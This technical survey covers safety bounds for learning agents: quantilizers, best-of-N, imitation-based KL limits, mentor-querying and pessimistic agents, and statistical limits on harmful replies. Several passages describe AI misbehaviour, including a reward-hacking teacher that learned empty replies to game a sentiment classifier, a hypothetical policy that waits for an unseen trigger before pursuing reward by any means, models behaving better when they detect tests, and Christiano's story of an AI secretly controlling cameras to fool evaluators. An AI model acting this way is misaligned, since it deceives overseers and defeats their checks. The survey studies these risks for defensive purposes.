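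Most regret bounds for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming either that the agent can recover from any mistake or that it returns to the start after each episode. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bound can also avoid it less obviously, by comparing the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. By that measure, an agent in a trap has no regret, because all its actions are now equally bad. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for sufficiently general problems of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter.

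An agent can do better only with information it did not get by trial and error. That information can come from a base policy that rarely does harm, a mentor, or recorded data.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base policy's actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If the base policy describes what people do, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the top 10 percent of human behavior.

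A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's, for any measure of harm that is never negative, even if the designers don't know what that measure is. With q = 0.01, a disaster that the base policy causes once in a thousand episodes could happen as often as once in ten.

In the refund example, the probability of the false promise reaches the limit. The promise has a base probability of 0.01 and the highest score, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes it 10 percent of the time, and one with q = 0.01 always makes it.

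MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the result, adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this limit on cost. Any strategy that makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution would exceed the limit if all the cost came from that action.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer's guarantee depends heavily on the cost never being negative. Suppose the score omits a cost that averages 0.01 under the base policy. If that cost is never negative, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an average cost of at most 0.1. If the cost can be as low as −0.05, small benefits from most actions could offset serious harm from the top-scoring tenth, and the quantilizer's average cost could reach 0.55. If the cost has no lower limit, only copying the base policy has a guarantee.

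Carey tested quantilizers on a car that has to escape a valley, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a flawed score. In all three, the quantilizers earned more true reward than agents trained to maximize the score. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the car and the pinball game. Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied. The theorem assumes exact sampling from the top fraction, whereas Carey trained networks to imitate the best recordings. Pinball had 380 recordings, so the top 1 percent is about four.

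### Best-of-N over one step and over ten

Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, since it makes no response more than N times as likely as the base policy does. At N = 16, a response with a base probability of one in a million has a probability below 16 in a million. This limit holds for any reward model, although the regret of best-of-N depends on the reward model's error. Sriraman and Block's rule, which picks at random from the top-scoring 1/M of responses, uses a sample to approximate a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

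A KL limit would protect much less here. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.84, and another policy with that divergence could give the same response 16.5 percent of the time.

The factor multiplies when an agent selects repeatedly within an episode. If it applies best-of-16 separately at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 16¹⁰ (about 10¹²) times as likely. Suppose a disaster requires ten specific actions in a row, each with a base probability of 1/16, and the reward model gives each the top score. The base policy would complete the sequence about once in a trillion episodes. Best-of-16 picks each action 64 percent of the time, so it completes the sequence in 1.2 percent of episodes.

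Drawing 16 complete episodes and choosing the best keeps the factor at 16. This is easy when the whole episode is one written reply. An agent in the physical world would need an accurate simulator, because it cannot try 16 episodes and keep one.

### When the base policy is itself an imitation

The base policy is usually trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a policy doesn't necessarily prevent an agent from doing things those people would never do.

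Suppose human agents never make false promises, but the imitator has too little data to rule them out and gives them a probability of 0.01. The KL divergence of the humans from the imitator is only 0.01, so the imitation looks excellent. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the humans, because it sometimes makes false promises.

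The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives more weight to shorter programs. Each model has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, then predicts that the demonstrator will pursue reward by any means. The demonstrations cannot distinguish the two because they do not contain the event. If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the original's weight. A trained policy can therefore wait for the event and then pursue reward forever, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats. Sampling 16 complete episodes from the imitator and choosing the best would give the same behavior a probability of at most 16 in a million.

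More demonstrations help very little. They rule out the simplest new events, so the twin needs a longer program, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the required length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also looked for the effect in a language model. They trained a policy to play a teacher talking with a student, using Mixtral-8x7B as both the student and the base policy. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. They capped the total KL divergence over each 256-token conversation at 10 or 20.

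The trained teachers learned to give empty replies. The student then tended to reply with nothing as well, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence from the base model came in the first few replies. After that, the base model also predicted silence, so continuing it added almost no divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher above the trained one 85 percent of the time under the KL limit of 10 and 89 percent under the limit of 20.

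A divergence of 10 roughly corresponds to making something 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave this way, though they did not measure how many do. In the experiment, a policy amplified a simple behavior that the imitator had failed to rule out, but this did not test the theorem's more worrying premise, that the simple behaviors include nearly optimal and dangerous ones.

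When conversations were longer but the total limit stayed the same, the divergence per token was lower than in shorter conversations. Silent replies were still about as frequent under the limit of 10, and they were more frequent under the limit of 20. Developers who monitor only the average divergence per token could mistake the lower average for an improvement.

### Asking an advisor

In the two-world example, one question to someone who knows the safe action solves the problem. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning builds on this. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and an advisor, and it proceeds as follows:

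1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, and follow the best policy for it for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check that every remaining hypothesis allows for the advisor taking it. If one does not, let the advisor choose.
3. Update the probabilities after each step, and discard any hypothesis that becomes too improbable.

The check in step 2 keeps the agent safe because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. Kosoy also assumes that the advisor takes the best long-term action with at least some minimum probability, and that one of the hypotheses is true. Under these assumptions, the average loss per step falls like T^(−1/4), where T is the effective length of the task, and the number of questions grows only like T^(1/4).

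The bound's constants are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions, an advisor who acts optimally at least 10 percent of the time, and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound is vacuous until T reaches about 28 million steps, even if mistakes short of a trap cause no loss. The bound falls to a tenth of the largest possible loss at about 280 billion steps, and over that period it allows about 2.8 million questions with probability 0.8. It also grows faster than the number of hypotheses, and the algorithm needs an optimal policy for each one, so nobody could run it with a hypothesis for every setting of a neural network.

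Plaut and colleagues extend the idea to an unlimited number of situations. Their agent asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike its earlier experience. They measure regret relative to the mentor, who need not be optimal, and prove that average regret and the rate of questions both fall to zero. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), covered only avoiding catastrophe, not earning high reward.

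The average regret falls like T^(−1/(2d+2)), where T is the number of steps and d is the number of dimensions in which situations can differ. Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 takes 10,000 steps for one dimension and 10²² for ten. For settings without a mentor, *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives a cautious algorithm that can abstain. Its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps if the distribution of inputs never changes.

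### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) requires only a mentor whom the designers trust not to cause a catastrophe, whereas Kosoy's advisor sometimes has to act optimally. The agent selects its world models, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case return across those models. It defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when the worst-case return is zero whatever the agent does.

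The safety proof also uses a twin, this time to protect people. For any event that has never happened, such as the deletion of all of a company's backups, the true model of the world has a twin in which rewards stop forever once the event occurs. No observation can rule out that twin beforehand. If β is high enough to include the twin, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks. Nobody has to define "catastrophe" or list the events to avoid.

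The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the twin's prior probability divided by w. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a limit of 1 percent requires 1 − β = 10⁻¹¹. The agent then has to plan for almost every world it can imagine. The protection ends once the event has happened, for example because the mentor caused it.

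Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking the mentor for help falls to zero. They give no rate for either, so a developer cannot calculate how many questions to expect. They assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and they say the agent is computationally tractable only for very simple classes of models.

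*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies pessimism to imitation. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any of the imitator's leading models of the demonstrator. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

In a toy example, the imitator learns to choose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency. It has 531,441 models of the demonstrator and 17 possible actions. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the demonstrator about 487 times per run, and no client quit. The theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking. With equal prior weights on the models, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum would only reach 32,768 even if the imitator were certain to ask at every step.

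A second theorem limits how often the imitator causes events that would be rare under the demonstrator. With the same numbers, it gives no useful limit unless the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The algorithm works far better in this example than the theorems guarantee, but a developer worried about one irreversible event would be relying on the example instead of the theorem.

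The 2024 paper proposes this imitator as the base policy for a KL penalty. If the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The penalty is then at least as strong as one measured from the demonstrator, and is infinite for any action the demonstrator would never take. PEPO's weights similarly use the lowest probability across several trained policies. But where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse such ensembles without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

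### Counting harms that have not happened

A developer can limit the probability of harm by counting harmful replies, whereas nobody can measure the prior probability of the true world. Suppose n independent trials contain no harmful replies. If the probability of harm were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. The probability of harm is therefore at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Establishing a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a harmful reply, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million. A single harmful reply raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

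*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to language models. The interval splits the permitted error equally between its upper and lower limits, so at 95 percent confidence the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. The paper's example uses 99 percent confidence, which raises the upper limit to about 5.3/n.

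The limit holds only for the conditions of the test. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's replies to one prompt at two temperatures, a setting that controls randomness. They found no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Several other things invalidate the limit or weaken it:

- Users may send prompts unlike those in the test, or search for ones that cause harm.
- Trials may not be independent. A hundred variations on each of 300 prompts can be worth little more than 300 trials.
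- The classifier may miss harm. If it catches only half of the harmful replies, the limit doubles to 6/n.
- A developer may retrain after each failure and report only the final clean run on the same prompts.
- The model may behave better when it detects a test.

Even a valid limit on the probability of harm can be too weak when the harm is irreversible. If the limit is one in 10,000 per reply, a service that sends a million replies a day could send 100 harmful ones daily. Keeping the chance of any harm in a million replies below 1 percent requires a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per reply, and showing this by testing takes 300 million trials without a harmful reply.

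The count can be combined with the N-fold limit. If 30,000 replies from the base policy are clean, best-of-16 gives a harmful reply with probability at most 16 × 3/30,000, or 0.0016. A developer could instead divide the same replies into 1,875 groups of 16, check only the winner of each, and, if all are clean, get a limit of 3/1,875, which is also 0.0016. Checking only the winners takes far fewer labels, but the limit from testing the base policy still holds after the developer replaces the reward model.

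Faster methods deliberately search for harm. Nazeri and colleagues describe one that samples from an unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference in probabilities between the two versions. If the unsafe version gives a harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. This method needs fewer samples, but it gives an estimate rather than a guarantee.

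One search method steers the model toward harmful replies and adds up the probabilities, under the unsteered model, of those it finds. The total is a guaranteed lower limit on the true probability of harm, so it can prove that a model is too dangerous but not that it is safe.

### Learning algorithms that can refuse

Philip Thomas and colleagues built statistical tests of this kind into learning algorithms, first in high-confidence policy improvement (2015) and then in a broader class they named Seldonian algorithms (2019). The user defines unacceptable behavior and sets the allowed probability of error, δ. The algorithm chooses a candidate policy on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. It returns the candidate only if the test shows, with confidence 1 − δ, that the policy's behavior is acceptable. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the current policy stays in place.

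This guarantee requires enough data that resemble future use, but unlike the mentor-based guarantees, it does not require the candidate models to include a true model of the world. If the data come from the current policy, the algorithm has to reweight each recorded episode by how much more likely the new policy makes it. When the new policy doubles the probability of each of ten actions, the weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Estimating an average between 0 and 1 to within 0.1 takes 150 episodes by a standard calculation (Hoeffding's inequality), but about 157 million with weights up to 1,024. Sharper inequalities reduce this number, but long tasks still require many episodes.

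In the two-world example, data from a policy that always chose action a contain no information about action b. A sound test therefore has to reject any policy that tries b, even in a world where b leads to something better.

### Use in deployed systems and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. No published safety case or publicly described deployment appears to rely on a quantilizer, delegative reinforcement learning or a pessimistic agent. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had trained a state-of-the-art language model with their proposed method, and that finding a practical way to approximate their imitator was an open question. Seldonian algorithms are practical to run, but they also appear to have no documented role in a deployed language model.

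Developers commonly use best-of-N, so the N-fold limit already applies wherever they sample whole replies. But they choose N for the quality of the replies, and no published safety case appears to cite the limit.

Statistical limits on rare harms are the closest to adoption. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes using its harm estimates to guide deployment decisions, and Nazeri and colleagues intend theirs for testing models offline. But there appears to be no published safety case for a language model whose conclusion depends on such a limit.

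Researchers have tested asking for help more widely than they have tested the theorems about it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda review experiments, including some on driving, in which a learner asks for help when it predicts a large error or when several models disagree. These learners needed few labels and did limited damage, but every experiment took place in an environment that restarts, so no mistake was permanent.

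## Deciding whether a bound should change a choice

A bound changes a decision only if it rules out the option a developer would otherwise take or reverses the ranking of two options. The two-world example with a trap rules out learning by trial and error alone. The early bounds for imitation learning reversed a ranking by placing expert corrections above recording more demonstrations. Many bounds do neither, though they may still explain a result or suggest an algorithm.

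### Five tests

Developers have to choose before they see results, so a bound can guide them only if they can measure its quantities in advance. They know the horizon, the number of demonstrations and the price of a label, but not the coverage of a policy they haven't trained yet or the angle between a learned reward and the true one.

The bound also has to be smaller than the largest possible loss at the scale in use. TRPO's guarantee is vacuous at the usual limits on KL divergence, so it can't help with choosing between a limit of 0.01 and one of 0.04. A vacuous bound may still rank options well, as the planning window did on BRIDGE, but researchers learned this by measuring it in 155 environments, not from the theorem.

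A ranking of two options by their bounds also has to hold once lower bounds are considered, and even then it can differ from how the options perform in practice. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, gives the example of linear programming, optimizing a linear function under linear constraints. The ellipsoid method takes polynomial time on every input, while Klee and Minty showed in 1972 that the simplex method takes exponential time on some. Yet the simplex method is far faster in practice and routinely handles millions of variables, because only contrived inputs slow it down that much.

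Assumptions rarely hold exactly, so it matters how quickly a guarantee weakens when they fail. In *At least it's an ethos?*, the Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) gives an example from control theory. The linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method for optimally steering a linear system, tolerates errors in its model of the system. But once the controller has to estimate the system's state from noisy measurements, it can become extremely fragile to the same errors. John Doyle showed, in an example known as "There Are None", that no safety margin is guaranteed in that case. Recht concludes that real robustness comes from engineering expertise, including years of simulation and pilot programs.

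Finally, the bound has to limit the loss that matters to the developer. A limit on average loss is of little use against one irreversible accident, and a limit on regret means little if the comparison policy performs poorly. In *Should Have Known Better* (2026), Recht imagines a player who guesses a sequence of reds and blues. A random guesser gets, on average, half the points of someone who knows the sequence. But if the colors are equally common, the guesser has zero average regret compared with someone who knows the sequence but has to name the same color every time, because that person is also right only half the time.

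Doing well by one comparison can also mean doing worse by another. An algorithm that splits its bets equally among several experts never falls behind their average. But *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average* proves that any algorithm whose total regret to the best expert grows no faster than √T over T rounds must, in the worst case, fall behind the average by an amount that also grows like √T. Ordinary regret also evaluates the alternative on the events that actually occurred, although customers might have behaved differently toward a different assistant.

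### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and corrections

Suppose the developer of the delivery robot can afford 10,000 demonstrations. An episode in which the expert corrects the robot at every step costs five times as much, so the same money buys 2,000 of them. The task has 100 steps worth 1 point each (H = R = 100), and a wrong action loses at most 2 points if the expert takes over immediately (μ = 2).

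Leaving out constants and confidence terms, the bound for cloning is R log|Π|/n. The bound that Foster and colleagues prove for a version of DAgger replaces R log|Π| with μ times a sum over the steps. Each term in the sum is the logarithm of the number of rules available at that step. If one network acts at every step, all 100 terms equal log|Π|, so the sum is H log|Π|. If every step has its own rule, the sum is log|Π|.

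The table's figures are based on a million candidates for the one network, or a million for each separate rule. The relative bounds are multiples of log|Π|/10,000 and account for the higher price of corrections.

| | Cloning, relative bound | Corrections, relative bound | Cloning, points | Corrections, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network at every step | 100 | 1,000 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| A separate rule for each step | 100 | 10 | 13.8 | 1.4 |

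The developer knows from the robot's design which row applies. With one network, corrections have the better bound only if they cost less than half as much as demonstrations. With separate rules, corrections have the better bound even at up to 50 times the price of demonstrations. The bound for corrections is the same number of points in both rows, and only the bound for cloning changes.

The comparison also depends on whether the expert sells labels one at a time. If the developer can buy single labels at five times the price of one demonstrated step, the budget covers 200,000 of them. The bound for STAGGER, which uses one label per episode, is then 0.014 points with one network, a tenth of the bound for cloning. But the robot would have to run 200,000 episodes to collect those labels.

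Lower bounds partly support both rows of the table. In the earlier example, suppose one episode in 2,000 starts on ice. The 2,000 corrected episodes miss the ice with probability 0.37, and the 10,000 demonstrations miss it with probability 0.007. The average loss is then about 0.009 points with corrections and 0.0002 with demonstrations. No other way of using the corrected episodes would help. For separate rules, Rajaraman and colleagues proved a real gap between the methods, μH against H².

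### How a slight mismatch reverses the order

The calculation assumes that some candidate network matches the expert exactly. If the best one instead disagrees with the expert on one step in 1,000, Foster and colleagues add a term to the bound for cloning with the 0-1 loss. The term is RH times that error rate, or 10 points here. They note that it is tight in general, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. The corresponding term for corrections is μH times the error rate, or 0.2 points, if the network errs no more often in the situations it reaches by itself. The totals are 10.1 points for cloning and 1.6 for corrections, so corrections now have the better bound even with one network.

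The order reverses at an error rate of about one step in 8,000. The developer can detect an error rate of that size with held-out demonstrations, but also has to find out whether it would fall with more data. The logarithmic loss has a guarantee without the factor of H, but that guarantee measures the mismatch by the χ² divergence between complete episodes, which is infinite if the best candidate gives zero probability to anything the expert does.

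Corrections can also help for a reason that neither H nor μ captures. In a two-step example by Foster and colleagues, the expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, while the right response to any first action is simple. A clone has to learn the pattern, and the more complex the pattern is, the more demonstrations it needs. A learner that receives corrections can get the first step wrong and learn in only a few episodes to repair it at the second.

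These reversals show why comparing two upper bounds is weak evidence about which method is better. Bounds of 0.14 and 1.4 points are compatible with true losses of 0.10 and 0.05, in which case the method with the worse bound performs better. A developer could spend 5 percent of the budget on each method, enough for 500 demonstrations and 100 corrected episodes, and compare the resulting policies on the robot. The developer can use the bounds to decide what to check before extrapolating from that trial: whether one network acts at every step, how much a single mistake hurts performance, and whether a larger network would match the expert better.

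### Reasons to plan for the worst case

Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst, which people often confuse. The most direct is that something may be optimizing against the developer. If a misaligned system proposes plans to a team of ten smart reviewers, it will probably find a harmful plan that they miss, however rare such plans are. This can also happen without malice, as in the refund example, where best-of-N finds the false promise because it has the highest score. When an adversary or a search selects the case, the worst case is close to what the developer should expect.

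If a process picks from a set of options without seeking out the bad ones, the risk depends on how common the bad ones are, and a theorem showing that one exists adds little. Shlegeris argues that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not specifically search for dangerous models. If half the policies it might find were aligned, the developer would have an even chance of getting an aligned one.

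Other reasons for assuming the worst case help researchers choose what to work on. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may still work on unusually bad scenarios, because extra effort changes the outcome most where success and failure are about equally likely. A comment on Shlegeris's post adds that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than realistic cases. A bound that rests on a pessimistic assumption can be worth proving for these reasons, but they don't make the assumption probable.

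Paul Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, bases a research program on worst-case thinking. He looks for competitive training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story ending in a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between proposing a method and inventing a story in which it fails. For example, an AI that searches for plans whose predicted camera footage looks good to human evaluators might find one that secretly gains control of the cameras and shows a convincing fiction. Christiano rejects plain human feedback as a solution to the worst case because of this story, without estimating how likely it is.

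Finding a single failure story is often easier than accurately describing how a method behaves in practice, so this kind of research can move quickly. Its results may also remain valid as AI changes. Christiano put the chance of finding a method that survives the search for failure stories at 25 to 50 percent, and did not expect a literal proof of safety. Experiments would still have to settle some questions, such as whether training an aligned model costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as training an unaligned one.

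The weak point is judging what counts as "plausible". The worst case for a graph algorithm is a graph that anyone can write down, but a story about the world always leaves something out. Christiano acknowledges the difference but considers it mostly one of degree. One commenter on *My research methodology* objected that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet anyone could make money betting that newly finished bridges will stay up. Another replied that the bet works only because people already know how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody yet knows how to do the same for advanced AI.

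Kosoy thinks the regret of any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must vanish in the long run when averaged over some natural prior, a distribution over the environments the algorithm might face. This is weaker than a guarantee for every environment. Kosoy expects that deep reinforcement learning already satisfies such a bound, although nobody has yet described the right prior or how fast the regret vanishes. Without those, the claim can guide research, but developers have no quantity to measure.

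### Reasons to discount it

Trained policies often do far better than worst-case bounds guarantee, as PPO did on Freeway and DAgger did on the kart track. Practitioners have noticed such gaps. A slide in the *2026 ICML Tutorial* (2026) about whether optimization theory is useless to them quotes Recht, who doubts that it "helps us do anything", and James Martens, who finds it "still a bit relevant".

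The more serious objection is that a bound may leave out the reason networks succeed. A network that can learn to read handwritten digits can also memorize digits with random labels, and it then does no better than chance on new ones. The architecture, number of parameters and training error can be identical in both cases, so a bound that depends only on those must allow for failure in both. Because the difference lies in the data, a theorem cannot predict when a network will stop generalizing, which is what a developer most needs to know, without an assumption about what makes real data learnable.

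Measurements are similarly limited, because they cover only the conditions tested. A method with good results but an exponential worst-case bound might encounter a hard case after its environment changes. If failures are visible and reversible, the developer can retrain or switch methods when performance drops, but good past results offer much less protection when failures are hidden or permanent.

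### Between the worst case and the average

Roughgarden proposes keeping the guarantee but letting it depend on a measurable property of the input. The example is a cache, a small fast memory that holds k pages of data. A request for any other page is a miss, and the computer has to discard a page to make room. An adversary can choose requests that make any deterministic discard rule miss every time, so ordinary worst-case analysis can't explain why discarding the least recently used page usually works better than discarding the page that has been in the cache longest.

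Real programs tend to request the same pages again soon. Let m be the length of the shortest run of requests that can include k + 1 different pages. Albers and colleagues proved in 2005 that, under a mild condition on how the number of different pages grows with the length of a run, the least-recently-used rule has a long-run miss rate of at most

$$\frac{k-1}{m-2}.$$

If n consecutive requests never involve more than √n different pages, rounded up, then m, the smallest number of consecutive requests that can include 101 different pages, is 10,001. A 100-page cache that discards the least recently used page then has a miss rate of at most 1 percent. No deterministic rule has a better guarantee, and a lower bound confirms that discarding the page that has been in the cache longest has a worse one for some request patterns. An engineer can estimate m from a log of past requests, and a limit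 of 1 percent is low enough to be informative.

The recoverability constant μ, the coverage coefficient and the effective horizon are all parameters of this kind, but μ is the easiest to measure. A developer can estimate it by deliberately making the robot err and having the driver take over.

Assuming a specific distribution of inputs gives sharper predictions, but in *Distributional Analysis* (2020), Roughgarden warns that it can lead researchers to overfit an algorithm to that distribution. Smoothed analysis is a compromise in which an adversary chooses the input and random noise then perturbs it slightly. It has been most effective for methods like simplex, whose bad inputs are rare and isolated. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) describes another option, learning a good algorithm from past problems similar to the ones ahead. This avoids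 assuming a formula for the inputs, but it requires a record of such problems, which nobody has for a new kind of accident.

Recht finds regret a sensible measure in some settings. If two slot machines have fixed average payouts, no strategy has a higher expected payout than always playing the better machine, so that is a natural standard for judging a player. The same reasoning applies to a trial that assigns patients to two treatments while learning which works better. In *Arbitrary Geometry* (2026), Recht doubts that regret against an adversary is useful by itself but shows that it implies useful results. If the data are independent samples, averaging turns a regret bound into a bound on error for new examples. Similar arguments give guarantees for stochastic gradient descent and for programs that learn poker by playing against themselves.

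Jacob Steinhardt defended such guarantees more strongly in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), arguing that they require neither a correct prior nor a correct model of the data. For example, a standard algorithm for combining 1,000 predictors makes at most 186 more expected mistakes over 10,000 rounds than the best predictor, whatever the sequence of outcomes. This excess of 1.9 percentage points is small enough to be useful. But if the best predictor is poor, the combination can be slightly worse and still meet the guarantee.

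### Mistake bounds that nobody can compute

A bound may be correct and still impossible to calculate in a reasonable time. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that bounds on how many mistakes a language model makes when it responds to a restricted request have this problem. They treat the response as a series of predictions about whether each token belongs to the safest response the model could give. For an ideal learner, the most mistakes an adversary can force equals a quantity called Littlestone's dimension. For example, if eight candidate responses produce all eight possible patterns of answers to three yes-or-no questions, the adversary can force three mistakes.

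No polynomial-time algorithm can calculate this dimension in general, or even approximate it to within a constant factor. The approximation result assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that make random choices. Spelda and Stritecky also assume that the model can produce the safe response and that users do not have full access to the set of safe responses. They conclude that, under these conditions, neither responsible users nor attackers can predict how many mistakes the model will make. They call this "safety symmetry" and consider it partly good news, because attackers cannot predictably break the model's alignment.

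The conclusion about attackers is stronger than the argument supports. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, not the value of Littlestone's dimension. The hardness result is also a worst-case theorem about the most difficult sets of responses, and a real model's set may be easier. The dimension cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, which always gives a crude upper limit. For a million safe responses, an ideal learner makes fewer than 20 mistakes. But that limit may be much too high, and a language model is not an ideal learner.

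The experiments used a handful of prompts about one sentence in a technical paper. GPT-4o gave an acceptable but different answer when given only the paper's title, and began with the expected sentence when given the full text. This shows that someone who knows the desired response can sometimes steer a model toward it, but it does not test whether the dimension is hard to compute for real models.

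The hardness result means a developer cannot wait for an exact mistake bound before deciding whether to release a model. The developer can still sample replies and limit the frequency of harmful ones. This does not require knowing the Littlestone dimension, and the frequency of harmful replies is closer to the loss that matters than a count of mispredicted tokens.
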